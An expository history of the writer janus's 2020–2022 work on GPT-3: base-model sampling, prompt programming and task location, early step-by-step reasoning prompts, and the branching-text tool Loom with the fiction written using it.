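# The origins of generative.ink: janus's writing on GPT-3, 2020–2022

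## How janus came to GPT-3 and started the site

janus is the pseudonym of a writer and researcher who studies how large language models behave, and generative.ink is janus's website. Its early posts are about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. They deal with how to write text that gets useful work out of such a model, how to explore the many continuations it can produce from one beginning, and what sort of thing the model is. A later essay, "Simulators" (2022), brought janus a wide readership among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

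Some of those readers went back to the older posts. One of them posted *Link to Language models are multiverse generators* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, to point out that janus's blog held several posts that had never appeared there and that had given the poster "lots of insight". The older posts are also of practical use because GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, trained only to predict text, and developers still start with a base model when they make a chat assistant. janus was writing when the base model itself was the product, so anyone with access could see how it behaved without further training.

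### GPT-3 and next-token prediction

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and in June opened a test version of its API, which let outside users and their programs send text to the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, 116 times as many as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. The essayist Gwern, whose page *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* began with experiments on the API that June, found that GPT-3 wrote better poems with no special training than GPT-2 had after training on poetry.

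OpenAI trained GPT-3 on hundreds of gigabytes of books, articles and web pages. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct token is already in the text.

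Generating text from the model takes one more step, called sampling. Suppose the prompt, the text a user supplies for the model to continue, is "The captain opened the letter and". In an invented example with only three possible next tokens, the model gives "read" a probability of 0.5, "laughed" 0.3 and "burned" 0.2. The program draws one of the three at random in those proportions. If it draws "burned", it adds that word to the end of the text and feeds the whole text back into the model, which produces new probabilities for the next word, with "it" now by far the most likely. If the program had drawn "laughed" instead, "it" would have been an unlikely next word, and the story would have continued differently.

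Two runs of this prompt pick the same first token with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so they differ at the first token about 62% of the time. If every later token had the same probabilities, two runs would agree for ten tokens with probability 0.38¹⁰, or roughly 6 in 100,000. Some tokens in real text are much more predictable, such as the one after "the United States of", but any paragraph has enough unpredictable ones that two runs will rarely match. *Multiversal views on language models* (2021), a paper that came out of the same work as the site, starts from this branching and treats language models as "multiverse generators".

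Users can also adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "read" in the example rises to about 0.66 and "burned" falls to about 0.11. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks "read" every time.

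In 2020, most people controlled GPT-3 mainly through the prompt. Gwern had retrained GPT-2 on poetry, but GPT-3 was too large for that, and OpenAI's API did not yet offer any kind of training. In the prompt, users could describe a task, show a few worked examples, or write the first lines of a document that would naturally continue with what they wanted. Gwern proposed thinking of this as a new kind of programming, with the prompt as the program.

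Base models take some getting used to for anyone who has only used chat assistants. Given the line "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "Paris", but it may also continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the internet and the line could easily belong to one. An assistant answers reliably because its developer has added instruction tuning, which is further training, often on human ratings, that rewards it for following requests.

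Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a September 2022 blog post based partly on conversations with janus, compares the older GPT-3 with the instruction-tuned version on the same prompts. Given an opening that promised the answer to whether God exists, the older model continued in the style of an average Facebook comment on theology, while the newer one was efficient and rather dull. The difference was sharper when the prompt called for a random number. The older model sometimes failed to produce one, in a different way each time, while the newer model, at the same temperature, nearly always gave 63. The extra training had apparently narrowed the spread of probabilities, though the newer model chose 63 more often than the 36% probability it assigned to that number. A temperature below 1 would produce such a gap.

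### From AI Dungeon to the API

janus first used GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that had appeared in 2019. The player types what a character does and a language model narrates what happens. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, a comparison of two works built on OpenAI's models, describes how much control this gave the player, who could stop the narration, edit it, ask for another attempt and choose what went into the game's memory.

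The game first ran on GPT-2, and its move to GPT-3 was noticeable to players. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported that Janelle Shane, an AI researcher and author, had tested an early version by playing as a goose. When Shane repeated the experiment in July 2020, the game handled the goose much better, and Shane called the difference in coherence "striking". This is one player's impression of one unusual test, but Gwern's figures also suggest an improvement. With the largest GPT-2, Gwern had read 50 to 100 poems to find one worth keeping. With GPT-3 and a good prompt, the number fell to about five, perhaps three.

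A ratio like that makes it practical for one person with a retry button to write a long piece. Each retry drew another continuation from the same prompt, so a persistent player saw firsthand the range of possibilities quantified in the sampling example. According to janus, the fiction became consistently good only after several weeks of play, partly because janus was at first more interested in exploring the model than in the finished text.

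janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, according to a rough estimate from janus's own circle, though nobody seems to have kept a log. janus later argued that people who had used GPT-3 at length understood it much better than researchers who had only read benchmark papers, and even that nobody could understand it without using it. A heavy user would be inclined to believe this, but the claim has some evidence behind it. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) found that prompts with no solved examples could significantly outperform prompts with several, contrary to what OpenAI's published evaluations had led people to expect.

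Direct access to the API came after the game. OpenAI was rationing access at the time, and Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who later worked with the volunteer group EleutherAI, recalled being "salty" about still not having it in August 2020. In janus's case, the acknowledgements in *Multiversal views on language models* thank OpenAI and Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at the company, for access. The paper's first version, dated February 12, 2021, mentions several months of testing, which must therefore have begun in 2020. It is unclear how much of the testing took place in the game and how much on the API, and the month in which API access began is unknown.

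AI Dungeon returned only a passage of story. Through the API, a user could set the temperature, see the probabilities the model had given to individual tokens, and call the model from their own programs. janus used the API to build Loom, an interface for generating and navigating branching text.

### The site and its names

The date generative.ink went up is uncertain. The nearest firm dates are those of the two papers, February 12 and February 15, 2021. The site's guide to prompting started as an adaptation of the second half of the later paper. The current version addresses a misreading of that paper, that examples in a prompt never help, so at least that passage must have been written after the paper came out. The guide also includes a correction dated November 18, 2021.

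The order of the first posts is also hard to settle. The guide mentions Loom as an app janus had already written, and it draws on another post, "Amplifying GPT-3 on closed-ended questions", which janus had at least begun by then. The post "Language models are multiverse generators" introduces Loom and shares its central idea with the first of the February papers. This suggests that janus wrote several posts around the start of 2021. It does not show which came first, and an earlier version of any of them could have gone up in 2020.

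Janus also seems to have written as moire. *loom*, a set of notes compiled with machine help, lists the site's post about Loom under the name Moire. That would be thin evidence alone, but it fits with *Janus*, a profile on cyborgism.wiki, which gives moire and repligate as other names for the same writer. EleutherAI credited a picture to "Janus" in July 2021, so the two names seem to have been in use in the same year, moire as a byline on the blog and janus in the chat group. By September 2022 Astral Codex Ten was introducing the writer only as Janus, a "pseudonym by request". It is not known when one name replaced the other.

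### EleutherAI

The name janus turns up in the chat group EleutherAI, which began in July 2020 on Discord, a platform for group text and voice chat. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, called it a decentralized research collective and "a glorified chat server" on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 033*). He said it had started as something of a joke among friends who thought it would be fun to build their own GPT-3.

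Computing power was a serious obstacle to building a model on the scale of GPT-3. EleutherAI (2021), in a history written for the group's first anniversary, recounts that Leahy still had access to many TPUs, Google's specialized chips for machine learning, from an earlier attempt to reproduce GPT-2. OpenAI had not released its training data, so the volunteers assembled their own collection, called the Pile, and published a paper on it on New Year's Day 2021. The cloud company CoreWeave then promised them free use of the graphics processors needed for a model of GPT-3's scale. While the group waited for that hardware, it released models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, and then one of 6 billion that performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 nearest to it in size. The largest model to come out of the effort, in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters, compared with 175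 billion for the full GPT-3.

EleutherAI gave alignment as one of its main reasons for doing this. Its members argued that outside researchers could not study the risks of large models if companies kept the models to themselves, and that companies had reasons to play those risks down. Publishing powerful models could also give careless or hostile users access to them, but the group thought that understanding of these systems was primitive and that wider access was the way to improve it. At EleutherAI, someone like janus, who had come to GPT-3 through a game, could spend months experimenting with a language model and have it count as research.

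According to the cyborgism.wiki profile of janus, janus first appeared on EleutherAI's Discord in 2020. The profile is an odd source to rely on, since it calls janus a "two-faced hyperobject interning as a human being", describes the writer as quasi-fictional, and lists the wiki itself among janus's projects. Still, the date is plausible, and EleutherAI's anniversary history confirms that janus was active there by the summer of 2021, as it includes a version of *The Alchemist*, after the painter Thomas Wijck, "as imagined by Janus".

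That picture came from the group's art channel, which had taken off after OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Members used CLIP to steer image generators with written prompts, and soon found that adding "unreal engine", the name of video-game software, made the results look much better. The internet is full of polished images whose captions mention that software. janus was doing something similar with GPT-3, asking it for lists of painting titles and then illustrating them with a generator that relied on CLIP.

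The profile also lists janus as an EleutherAI administrator, but this is unconfirmed. The anniversary history shows several members making server-wide announcements, but not janus, who is also absent from EleutherAI's later account of its second year. Neither history is a staff list, and such histories tend to leave out chores like running a chat server, so the claim could easily be true. The profile's "Conjecture Founder" entry is also unconfirmed. According to EleutherAI's later account, Conjecture, an alignment company that grew out of the group, had three founders and five early employees. Astral Codex Ten writes only that janus works there.

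An intellectual link is better attested. Leo Gao, an EleutherAI member who later joined OpenAI to work on alignment, had written an essay called "Building AGI Using Language Models", and janus's prompting guide quotes it at a key point in the argument. janus observes that a neural network that learns tic-tac-toe from human games doesn't need to model human minds, even though humans chose every move, because a much simpler rule accounts for the moves. Gao's essay gave a reason to think language is different, since natural language carries information about the entire world, while a game record covers only a board. To predict what people will write next, a system would then need some model of the things they write about, including other people.

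The argument strictly applies only to a perfect predictor, and janus granted that GPT-3 was far from one. The guide also draws more on Gwern, whom it quotes repeatedly and recommends as the fullest source on the subject, than on anyone at EleutherAI. But the passage from Gao supports the practical advice that follows it. If the model has learned to predict human writers, a person writing a prompt should ask what sort of writer, in what sort of document, would go on to write the text they want.

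## Writing on how to prompt GPT-3, 2021

In early 2021, people who had worked out how to get good results from GPT-3 mostly shared what they knew on blogs and social media. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* was an attempt to turn some of this knowledge into a method. janus knew of no other formal publication on the subject, and developed the method further in the site's guide, "Methods of prompt programming". The guide is more useful than the paper for judging the methods because it prints several of GPT-3's failures in full.

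### What the examples in a prompt do

OpenAI had tested GPT-3 with 0-shot prompts, which contain no solved examples of the task, and few-shot prompts, which contain some. Scores rose with the number of examples, and 0-shot scores were often less than half the many-shot scores. OpenAI called its paper "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", and many readers concluded that GPT-3 learned a task from the examples in the prompt. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* proposed that the examples mostly show the model which of its already learned tasks to perform, a process the paper calls task location.

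Translation is a natural test case. Ten example translations cannot teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after reading them must have learned the vocabulary and grammar in training. If the examples only make the task clear, a prompt that does so without examples should work about as well.

The paper tested this on French-to-English translation with Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API. OpenAI had not published their sizes, and the paper compared them with OpenAI's earlier results for models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Babbage and Curie were actually smaller, at about 1.3 and 6.7 billion. One of the paper's two new prompts contained only the word "French", a colon and the sentence to translate, followed on the next line by the word "English" and another colon. The other introduced a French phrase and then a "masterful French translator" who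 "flawlessly translates the phrase into English".

The scores are in BLEU, a standard measure that compares a machine's translation with a human one. It is based on the share of the machine's single words that also occur in the human translation, and the equivalent shares for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, times 100, with a deduction if the output is too short. If the human translation is "The captain opened the letter at dawn" and the machine's differs only in using "sunrise" for "dawn", the shares are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, their product is 3/7, and the score is about 81. A good synonym therefore lowers the score, and researchers normally compute BLEU over a large set of sentences so that individual word choices matter less.

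| Prompt | Babbage (published results: 6.7-billion-parameter model) | Curie (published results: 13-billion-parameter model) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published result, 0-shot | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's published result, 1-shot | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's published result, 64-shot | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's prompt rerun, 0-shot | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt rerun, 1-shot | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's prompt rerun, 10-shot | 25.1 | 27.9 |
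| Plain colon prompt, 0-shot | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain colon prompt, 1-shot | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain colon prompt, 10-shot | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator prompt, 0-shot | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, while OpenAI's style of prompt, rerun with ten examples, scored 27.9. On Babbage, the colon prompt scored lower than the rerun prompt, 23.5 to 25.1, but the paper's text reports the win without noting this exception. The master translator prompt beat the rerun 10-shot prompt on both models.

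OpenAI's published 64-shot scores are higher than any 0-shot score in the table, but they come from the larger models. The paper used ten examples because API limits prevented a rerun with 64. Of the four reruns with a published counterpart, three scored lower than OpenAI had reported (24.1 against 31.4 for the 1-shot prompt on Curie). The paper suggested that the API had changed or that OpenAI had used unpublished settings, but the difference in model size could also explain the gap. These results don't show whether 64 examples would have beaten the colon prompt on the system the paper used.

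The colon prompt's scores are probably better evidence for task location. Adding ten examples to the prompt raised its score by only 0.1 on Curie and 0.6 on Babbage, so the examples contributed almost nothing once the layout had made the task clear. Adding a single example lowered the score by more than five points on both models. Based on GPT-3's outputs, the paper attributed this drop to "semantic contamination", in which the model treats the example as the start of a story and the example's content leaks into the next answer.

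The outputs also suggested why OpenAI's 0-shot prompt had done so badly. Often GPT-3 did not translate the sentence, but continued with another French sentence or printed underscores, as if for a student to fill in. Curie scored 18.7 with this prompt and 33.3 with the colon prompt. If the non-attempts scored zero and the remaining translations were as good as those from the colon prompt, about 44% of Curie's outputs would have to be non-attempts to explain the difference. This estimate is rough, since the paper did not count them. The paper predicted that 0-shot and 64-shot scores would be close once non-attempts were excluded, and recommended that benchmarks report scores with and without them, but it did not run the comparison.

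Results on a single task can show that a prompt can cause a low 0-shot score, but not how often this happens. The paper reports the same pattern in most of OpenAI's worst 0-shot results, especially in question answering, but gives no scores for them, and limited budget and time restricted the published test to translation. Translation also favours the hypothesis, because GPT-3 had clearly learned French in training. The guide gives an example at the other extreme, an invented language called Roish in which every word ends in "ro". GPT-3 could not have learned that rule under that name from its training documents, so a prompt has to explain or demonstrate it.

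Results for one or two prompts may not carry over to other models, either. EleutherAI compared differently worded prompts on five models, three of them versions of GPT-3, and found basically no correlation between models in how the prompts ranked. This was surprising because the models were trained on similar data.

Later evidence partly supports the hypothesis. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues gave a model worked examples from the wrong subject. Multiple-choice commonsense examples raised its score on multiple-choice algebra from 22.4% to 31.9%, so they must have conveyed something other than algebra, such as the form of a reasoned answer. Examples from the algebra test itself raised the score to 39.0%. The commonsense examples fell much further short on a set of arithmetic word problems, which had a different answer format. They raised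 the score from 17.7% to 27.0%, while examples from the arithmetic set raised it to 88.2%.

In the guide, janus replied "Certainly not!" to some readers who took the 2021 paper to mean that 0-shot prompts are always better. Examples are often the best way to convey an unusual format or a task that is easier to show than to describe, but they can also mislead. janus describes an attempt to generate fake Google results in which GPT-3, given real results as examples, put a Wikipedia page at the top even for searches that no Wikipedia title would match. A prompt without examples imitated the variety of real searches better.

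In a more striking case, one of the site's posts reported that GPT-3 got steadily worse at sorting lists as examples were added after a description of the task. A LessWrong commenter who repeated the test on davinci-002, a later OpenAI base model, mostly could not reproduce this result. That model sorted five-item lists easily whatever the prompt, and on Mixtral 8x7B, a base model from another company, the differences between prompts were too small to distinguish from noise.

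### Telling the model what to do

The simplest method in the guide is direct specification, which means identifying the task. "Translate French to English" is a direct specification, and so is a request to rephrase a paragraph so that a second grader can understand it. The colon prompt also counts because its layout identifies the task without naming it. These prompts rely on the model having already learned the task and don't explain how to do it. janus compares them to calling a function in a program.

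For tasks that would take a paragraph to describe, janus recommends specification by proxy, which uses a familiar character or situation in place of the description. A base model produces a plausible continuation of its prompt, and a conversation that opens with demands to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes might well continue as a comedy in which one speaker is always wrong and the other grows increasingly exasperated. A dialogue between a teacher and a student already implies all three qualities, and there are many such dialogues for the model to have learned from. Similarly, asking a moral question of Gandhi or Ayn Rand uses the person's name in place of a long list of opinions and assumptions.

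Either kind of prompt can still produce text the user does not want. janus points out that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways that any person might continue a prompt, so the model resembles a "superposition of authors", an idea janus returns to in "Simulators". A good prompt should therefore be inconsistent with unwanted continuations.

The guide illustrates this with a prompt that begins "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. GPT-3 often continues in French, because the passage to be translated might have several sentences. A line break after the sentence makes English more likely. Changing the instruction to "this French sentence" also helps, as does putting the sentence in quotation marks, although it could still be dialogue within a longer French passage. Ending the prompt with a line containing only the word "English" and a colon makes an English continuation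 almost certain, since hardly any document would continue from there in French. On this view, a long run of examples works for a similar reason, because a document with twenty translated pairs almost certainly continues with another translation.

janus suggests testing a change to a prompt by measuring how it affects the probability the model gives to the exact wording of the correct answer. Drawing samples is the more obvious test, but if the model is right once in fifty attempts, it takes many samples to notice an improvement. Measuring the probability works only if the user already knows the answer and can see the model's token probabilities.

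### Reasoning before the verdict

GPT-3 did much worse on exam questions than its fluent writing suggested, and barely beat random guessing on parts of one large multiple-choice test. The paper attributed this partly to the format. GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If the first token has to be the answer, the model must do all the work before producing it, while a person taking the same exam can use scratch paper. When the model writes out intermediate steps, it can read each one while working on the next, and it may be able to do every step even if it can't solve the whole problem at once.

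Others had already tried this. The paper cites Gwern for the point that a problem too hard to solve in one pass may be solvable in pieces. It also cites experiments by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid, who used AI Dungeon dialogues to make GPT-3 break mathematics problems into steps and check possible answers one by one.

Another of its sources, Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), describes adding up a list of numbers with two separate sessions of GPT-3 in the same game. One session removed the first number from the list, and the other added it to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, all correct, with two retries where GPT-3 had failed to answer. GPT-3 was less reliable with larger numbers. For 455 plus 38, it gave 483 instead of 493, even though its output included a claim that it had remembered to carry.

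In these experiments a person guided the model through the procedure, which is impractical for a benchmark with thousands of questions. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* suggested that a generic phrase could often replace the person, because GPT-3 had been trained on many procedures for solving problems and might only need a cue to start one.

The order of reasoning and answer matters too. A model that answers first is likely to then justify whatever it picked, so janus recommends a phrase such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices" to delay the answer. An experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) later supported this advice. A 137-billion-parameter Google model solved 6.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered directly, 14.3% when it reasoned first, and 6.1% when it reasoned after answering.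 It solved 6.4% when it printed filler instead of reasoning, which suggests that the content of the steps matters, not just the extra tokens.

Letting the model write freely makes the answer harder for a program to find, because the reasoning can be of any length and may never reach a conclusion. The paper and the guide propose counterfactual parsing as a solution. After each token, the program calculates the probability that the words "Thus, the correct answer is" would come next, by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each given the ones before it. This probability should be low in the middle of an argument and high at its end. The program inserts the phrase where the probability peaks and lets the model finish the sentence. It can recognise a peak only after the probability has started to fall, so it has to let the model write a little further and then cut the text back.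 Neither the paper nor the guide reports how often the method finds the right place.

### Metaprompts

A prompt written for one kind of problem usually beat a general one, but a person had to spend time writing it. A metaprompt is a general phrase or template that, combined with a particular question, leads the model to write its own specific instructions. "This problem asks us to" is a metaprompt, because the model has to complete it by restating the problem. A longer one in the guide, the Expert Generator, is a brief story about a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. The model fills in the expert's qualifications and name, and that expert is then asked the question.

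The guide tests four metaprompts on several questions, and marks GPT-3 right on two of the seven attempts with a known answer. One success came when the Expert Generator chose Carl Sagan to explain why the sky is blue. The other came on a school analogy question, which asked for the pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". janus was not very impressed by the second, and suspected GPT-3 would have failed if the correct pair had not been listed first.

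The most instructive failure came on a short algebra problem: if f(x) = x*x, what is f(f(3))? Since f(3) is 9, the answer is f(9), or 81. Given the metaprompt "To solve this problem,", GPT-3 correctly wrote that f(f(x)) equals f(x)*f(x), but then expanded this to x*x*x instead of x*x*x*x and answered 27.

With "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", the model gave 27 again, this time in the first line of its working. It then calculated that f(3) is 9, but repeated 27 instead of multiplying 9 by 9. This looks very much like the rationalizing janus warned about. The Expert Generator did no better. The model chose John von Neumann as the expert, then wrote again and again that he stared silently at the questioner.

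The paper presented the second of these solutions as a demonstration of the method, without noting that the answer was wrong. janus later admitted to thinking such reasoning was correct until someone pointed out the error months afterwards, which explains the guide's November 2021 correction. Errors in written reasoning can be easy to miss, even for a careful reader who knows the model well, as janus did, and even in two lines of algebra.

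The paper also shows only part of GPT-3's response to the analogy question, a sensible four-step plan prompted by the phrase "splitting it into steps". The guide includes the rest, in which GPT-3 followed the plan but began repeating the same sentence about each pair of words and chose the wrong pair. janus blamed the repetition, which by the elimination step had GPT-3 rejecting every pair in the same words. To avoid this, the guide recommends giving the model each part of a problem separately, which janus had tried with "some success" in the post "Amplifying GPT-3 on closed-ended questions".

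### The link to chain-of-thought prompting

Within about a year, researchers with larger budgets had measured the effect that janus had described. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) also argued that a model struggles with multi-step calculation because it must answer in one pass, and called its solution a "scratchpad", nearly the same name janus had used. The researchers mostly trained models to write out the steps, but they also tried putting four worked examples in the prompt without training. Prompted this way, a large model evaluated polynomials correctly 20.1% of the time with the scratchpad, compared with 8.8% when it answered directly. The paper does not cite the 2021 prompting paper, so the researchers may well have reached the idea independently.

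Wei and colleagues gave the technique its lasting name, chain-of-thought prompting. They wrote few-shot prompts in which every example included its reasoning. These prompts raised a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's score on the school mathematics problems from 15.6% to 46.9%. Most models under about 10 billion parameters did worse with them, which is a reason to doubt that reasoning prompts would have helped Babbage or Curie. Wei and colleagues list the 2021 paper in their references but do not mention it in their discussion of related work.

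Kojima's team came closest to janus's version, and they discuss the paper. Their method adds "Let's think step by step" after the question, with no examples, and then asks for the result with a second phrase, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Counterfactual parsing inserts a very similar phrase, but their program adds its phrase only after the model finishes. They also tested the 2021 phrase, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", on the arithmetic word problems. It scored 72.2%, compared with 78.7% for their own phrase and 17.7% for asking directly.

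Kojima and colleagues add that the earlier paper treated its phrase as specific to one task and never measured it against alternatives. The first criticism seems unfair, because the paper called the phrase generic and applied it to both the algebra problem and the analogy question. The second is correct and more important, because two or three printed examples could not have shown that the phrase worked. The 72.2% comes from a 2022 model with instruction tuning, so it does not show how well the phrase worked on the base model that janus was using. Examples still helped, as janus had said they could, and the score reached 93.0% with eight worked examples in the prompt.

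Developers have since moved much of this technique from the prompt into training, so users of the resulting models have little reason to ask them to think step by step. A 2025 article in IEEE Spectrum described step-by-step reasoning as the basis of models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open mathematics problem in one shot in May 2026.

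The wording and layout of a prompt can still matter. *Optimizing Example Ordering for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that changing only the order of the examples affects how well a model performs. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still treats chain-of-thought and scratchpad prompts as working methods, but notes that a scratchpad keeps intermediate results available without checking that each step follows from the last. GPT-3 had failed in this way when it wrote down that f(3) was 9 and then did not use it.

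## Branching text, Loom and the fiction made with it

A base model continues the same prompt differently on each run. Most programs in 2020 showed the user one continuation at a time and discarded the others. *Multiversal views on language models*, which appeared in the proceedings of workshops on user interfaces in April 2021, proposed keeping them all. A program can sample several continuations of a prompt, then several continuations of each of those, building a tree with the prompt at its root. With three continuations at every point, the tree has 3 passages in its first generation, 9 in its second and 243 in its fifth. The paper and the site's companion post, "Language models are multiverse generators", call this tree a multiverse.

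Each path from the root to a tip is one complete text, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the earlier example of the captain's letter, "burned" had a probability of 0.2. If the model then gave "it" a probability of 0.9, 18% of continuations would begin with "burned it".

### The comparison with quantum mechanics

The word "multiverse" comes from physics. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of reality with its own copy of the observer, and the branches soon stop affecting one another. In an unpublished text quoted in *A note on semiotic physics*, janus compared the model to the law that governs how the world changes over time, sampling to the collapse of the wavefunction (the mathematical description of a quantum state), and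 a finished text to one branch.

The analogy is loose. The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse. Quantum branches also have amplitudes, complex numbers that can cancel each other out, while token probabilities are positive and can't cancel. Most of a language model's tree is never computed. If the program draws "burned", it doesn't compute what would have followed "laughed" unless somebody asks, whereas a believer in many worlds thinks the other branches are as real as this one.

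A computer can save a text at any point and try something else from there, whereas no observer can visit another quantum branch. For a writer, this is the most useful difference between the two. The case for a branching interface depends only on how sampling works, so it would be just as strong if the many-worlds interpretation were false.

*Multiversal views on language models* also distinguishes two ways a story can branch. Suppose a hero is trapped, and a mysterious mentor offers a way out. The text has not settled whether the mentor is good or evil, although one or the other is already true in the world of the story. The paper calls this interpretational multiplicity, meaning that several presents fit the same words. Even if the mentor is good, the escape might succeed or fail. This is dynamic multiplicity, in which one present can lead to several futures.

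A language model samples from both at once. It has no hidden record of the mentor's loyalties, so the mentor may turn out to be a traitor in one continuation and a friend in the next, and both fit the text so far. Reading a few continuations can help a writer notice an ambiguity they had missed. The paper argues that readers do something similar, since suspense depends on imagining several versions of what is going on.

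### How Loom works

AI Dungeon, where janus had started, was a poor tool for exploring such a tree. In the site's post about Loom, which *Multiverse Writing* quotes at length, janus described AI Dungeon's adventures as "single-history". The game saved only one version of a passage, however often a player retried it. To keep other versions, a player had to duplicate the whole adventure, and because the game did not record where two copies had diverged, a few rounds of duplication left many copies that were hard to keep track of. janus wrote Loom for personal use, and used it for all writing with GPT-3 and for testing prompts.

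A session in Loom starts with a prompt, which becomes the root node of a tree. The user chooses how many continuations to generate and how long they should be, and Loom attaches each one to the root as a child. The user reads them, moves to a promising one and generates again from there. The model receives only the text on the path leading to that node, so the rejected siblings don't affect what comes next. They stay in the tree in case the user wants to return to them.

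Loom has two main views. The read view shows a node and all its ancestors as an ordinary page of text. The tree view shows the nodes and the links between them, and lets the user collapse parts of the tree or temporarily treat any node as the root. Because trees soon grow too large to navigate by following links, the user can also search a tree, bookmark its nodes and divide it into chapters.

The user can rewrite any node, split it in two, merge it with its parent or move it elsewhere in the tree. According to the software's documentation, *loom*, the user can also save an edit as a new sibling, which preserves the original, and swap a single token for one of the alternatives. The writer still has to combine the best parts of two separate branches into one passage. Loom allows a node to have more than one parent, so two branches can lead to the same event. It also allows loops, which suit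 stories about time travel.

The paper explains that so much work went into editing because an interface can make its user lazy. When generating text is easy and changing it is awkward, people tend to click through the model's suggestions as if they were playing a text adventure. That can be fun and is a quick way to explore, but the paper's aim was for the writer and the model to influence each other.

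The testers found it surprisingly easy to keep a long story consistent, even though GPT-3 could read only a limited amount of text at a time. The paper attributes this to interpretational multiplicity. Once the model can no longer read the early chapters, the current page is compatible with many different pasts, including the one the writer remembers. Some continuations will happen to fit that past, and the writer keeps those. The writer can supply any specific fact with a short reminder in the text or in a separate memory that Loom adds to the prompt.

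### Where to branch

The simplest way to grow a tree automatically is to branch after a fixed number of tokens, but this puts many of the branches in the wrong places. Where the model gives one token a probability above 99%, forcing a different one is likely to produce nonsense. At other points, several tokens could each lead to a sensible and quite different story.

Adaptive branching uses the model's probabilities to tell these cases apart. The program collects different next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then starts a branch from each. With a threshold of 0.8, if the most likely token has a probability of 0.99, it passes the threshold alone and the text continues as a single branch. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first two tokens reach only 0.7, the third brings the total to 0.9, and the program makes three branches.

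This calculation takes the tokens in order of probability, but the paper describes sampling them at random. In the second case, a program that samples without repeats stops at three tokens about 79% of the time and otherwise needs all four.

In a stretch of ten tokens where eight are nearly certain and two have the four-way spread above, the ordered version produces 3 × 3 = 9 texts. Branching three ways at every token would produce 59,049, and most of them would contain a bad token where there was only one good way to continue.

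### What the first users reported

The evidence that Loom helped anyone write better is thin. The 2021 paper had five test users, who worked with GPT-3 to produce the equivalent of thousands of pages, which the paper describes as often astonishing in their ingenuity and beauty. Three of the five reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before. The paper does not describe what the other two thought, and it had no comparison group using GPT-3 in an ordinary linear editor. It concludes that the results "leave no doubt" about the power of language models as writing assistants. But a trial like this cannot separate the effect of Loom's tree structure from the novelty of GPT-3 or the enthusiasm of people who volunteer for such tests. The paper is more cautious about the interface, and reports that design flaws could easily damage users' sense of owning the work.

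Other programmers copied the idea. deepfates describes the program *textile* as "a loom for language models", so the name of janus's tool has become a common noun, at least among people who make such tools.

### "Prophecies" and "Variant Extrusion"

janus used base models and Loom to write fiction, some of it about text that generates worlds. "Prophecies" is a chronological series of quotations that seem to foreshadow GPT. It opens with lines that Ovid gave to the god Janus, and passes through Milton, Borges-like fantasies and computer scientists on its way to the present. The dates then run on into the future, where the model wrote the quotations. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, the introduction to a bound collection of janus's posts, adds that some of the quotations dated before the crossover are generated too, and that janus has since inserted real ones as the years caught up. A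 note at the top of the piece warns that some quotes are apocryphal. Readers should take this seriously, because invented words appear there under the names of real people.

"Variant Extrusion" is presented as chapter 32.5 of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. janus gave the model a passage of the novel to continue. In the continuation, Professor Quirrell teaches Harry about magical books that contain every way their stories could go, and about spirits that are self-aware only on the page. A slide begins to type itself. Harry guesses that reading the page creates a universe that follows his thoughts, and Quirrell seems pleased.

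janus told Astral Codex Ten that stories most often turn in this direction after the model makes a mistake. Suppose it is writing a Victorian story and a character takes out a cell phone. The phone is now part of the text that the model has to continue. Few human authors put a phone in a straightforward Victorian novel, but one might do so in a story about a dream or a simulation. The characters therefore start to remark on the inconsistencies in their world.

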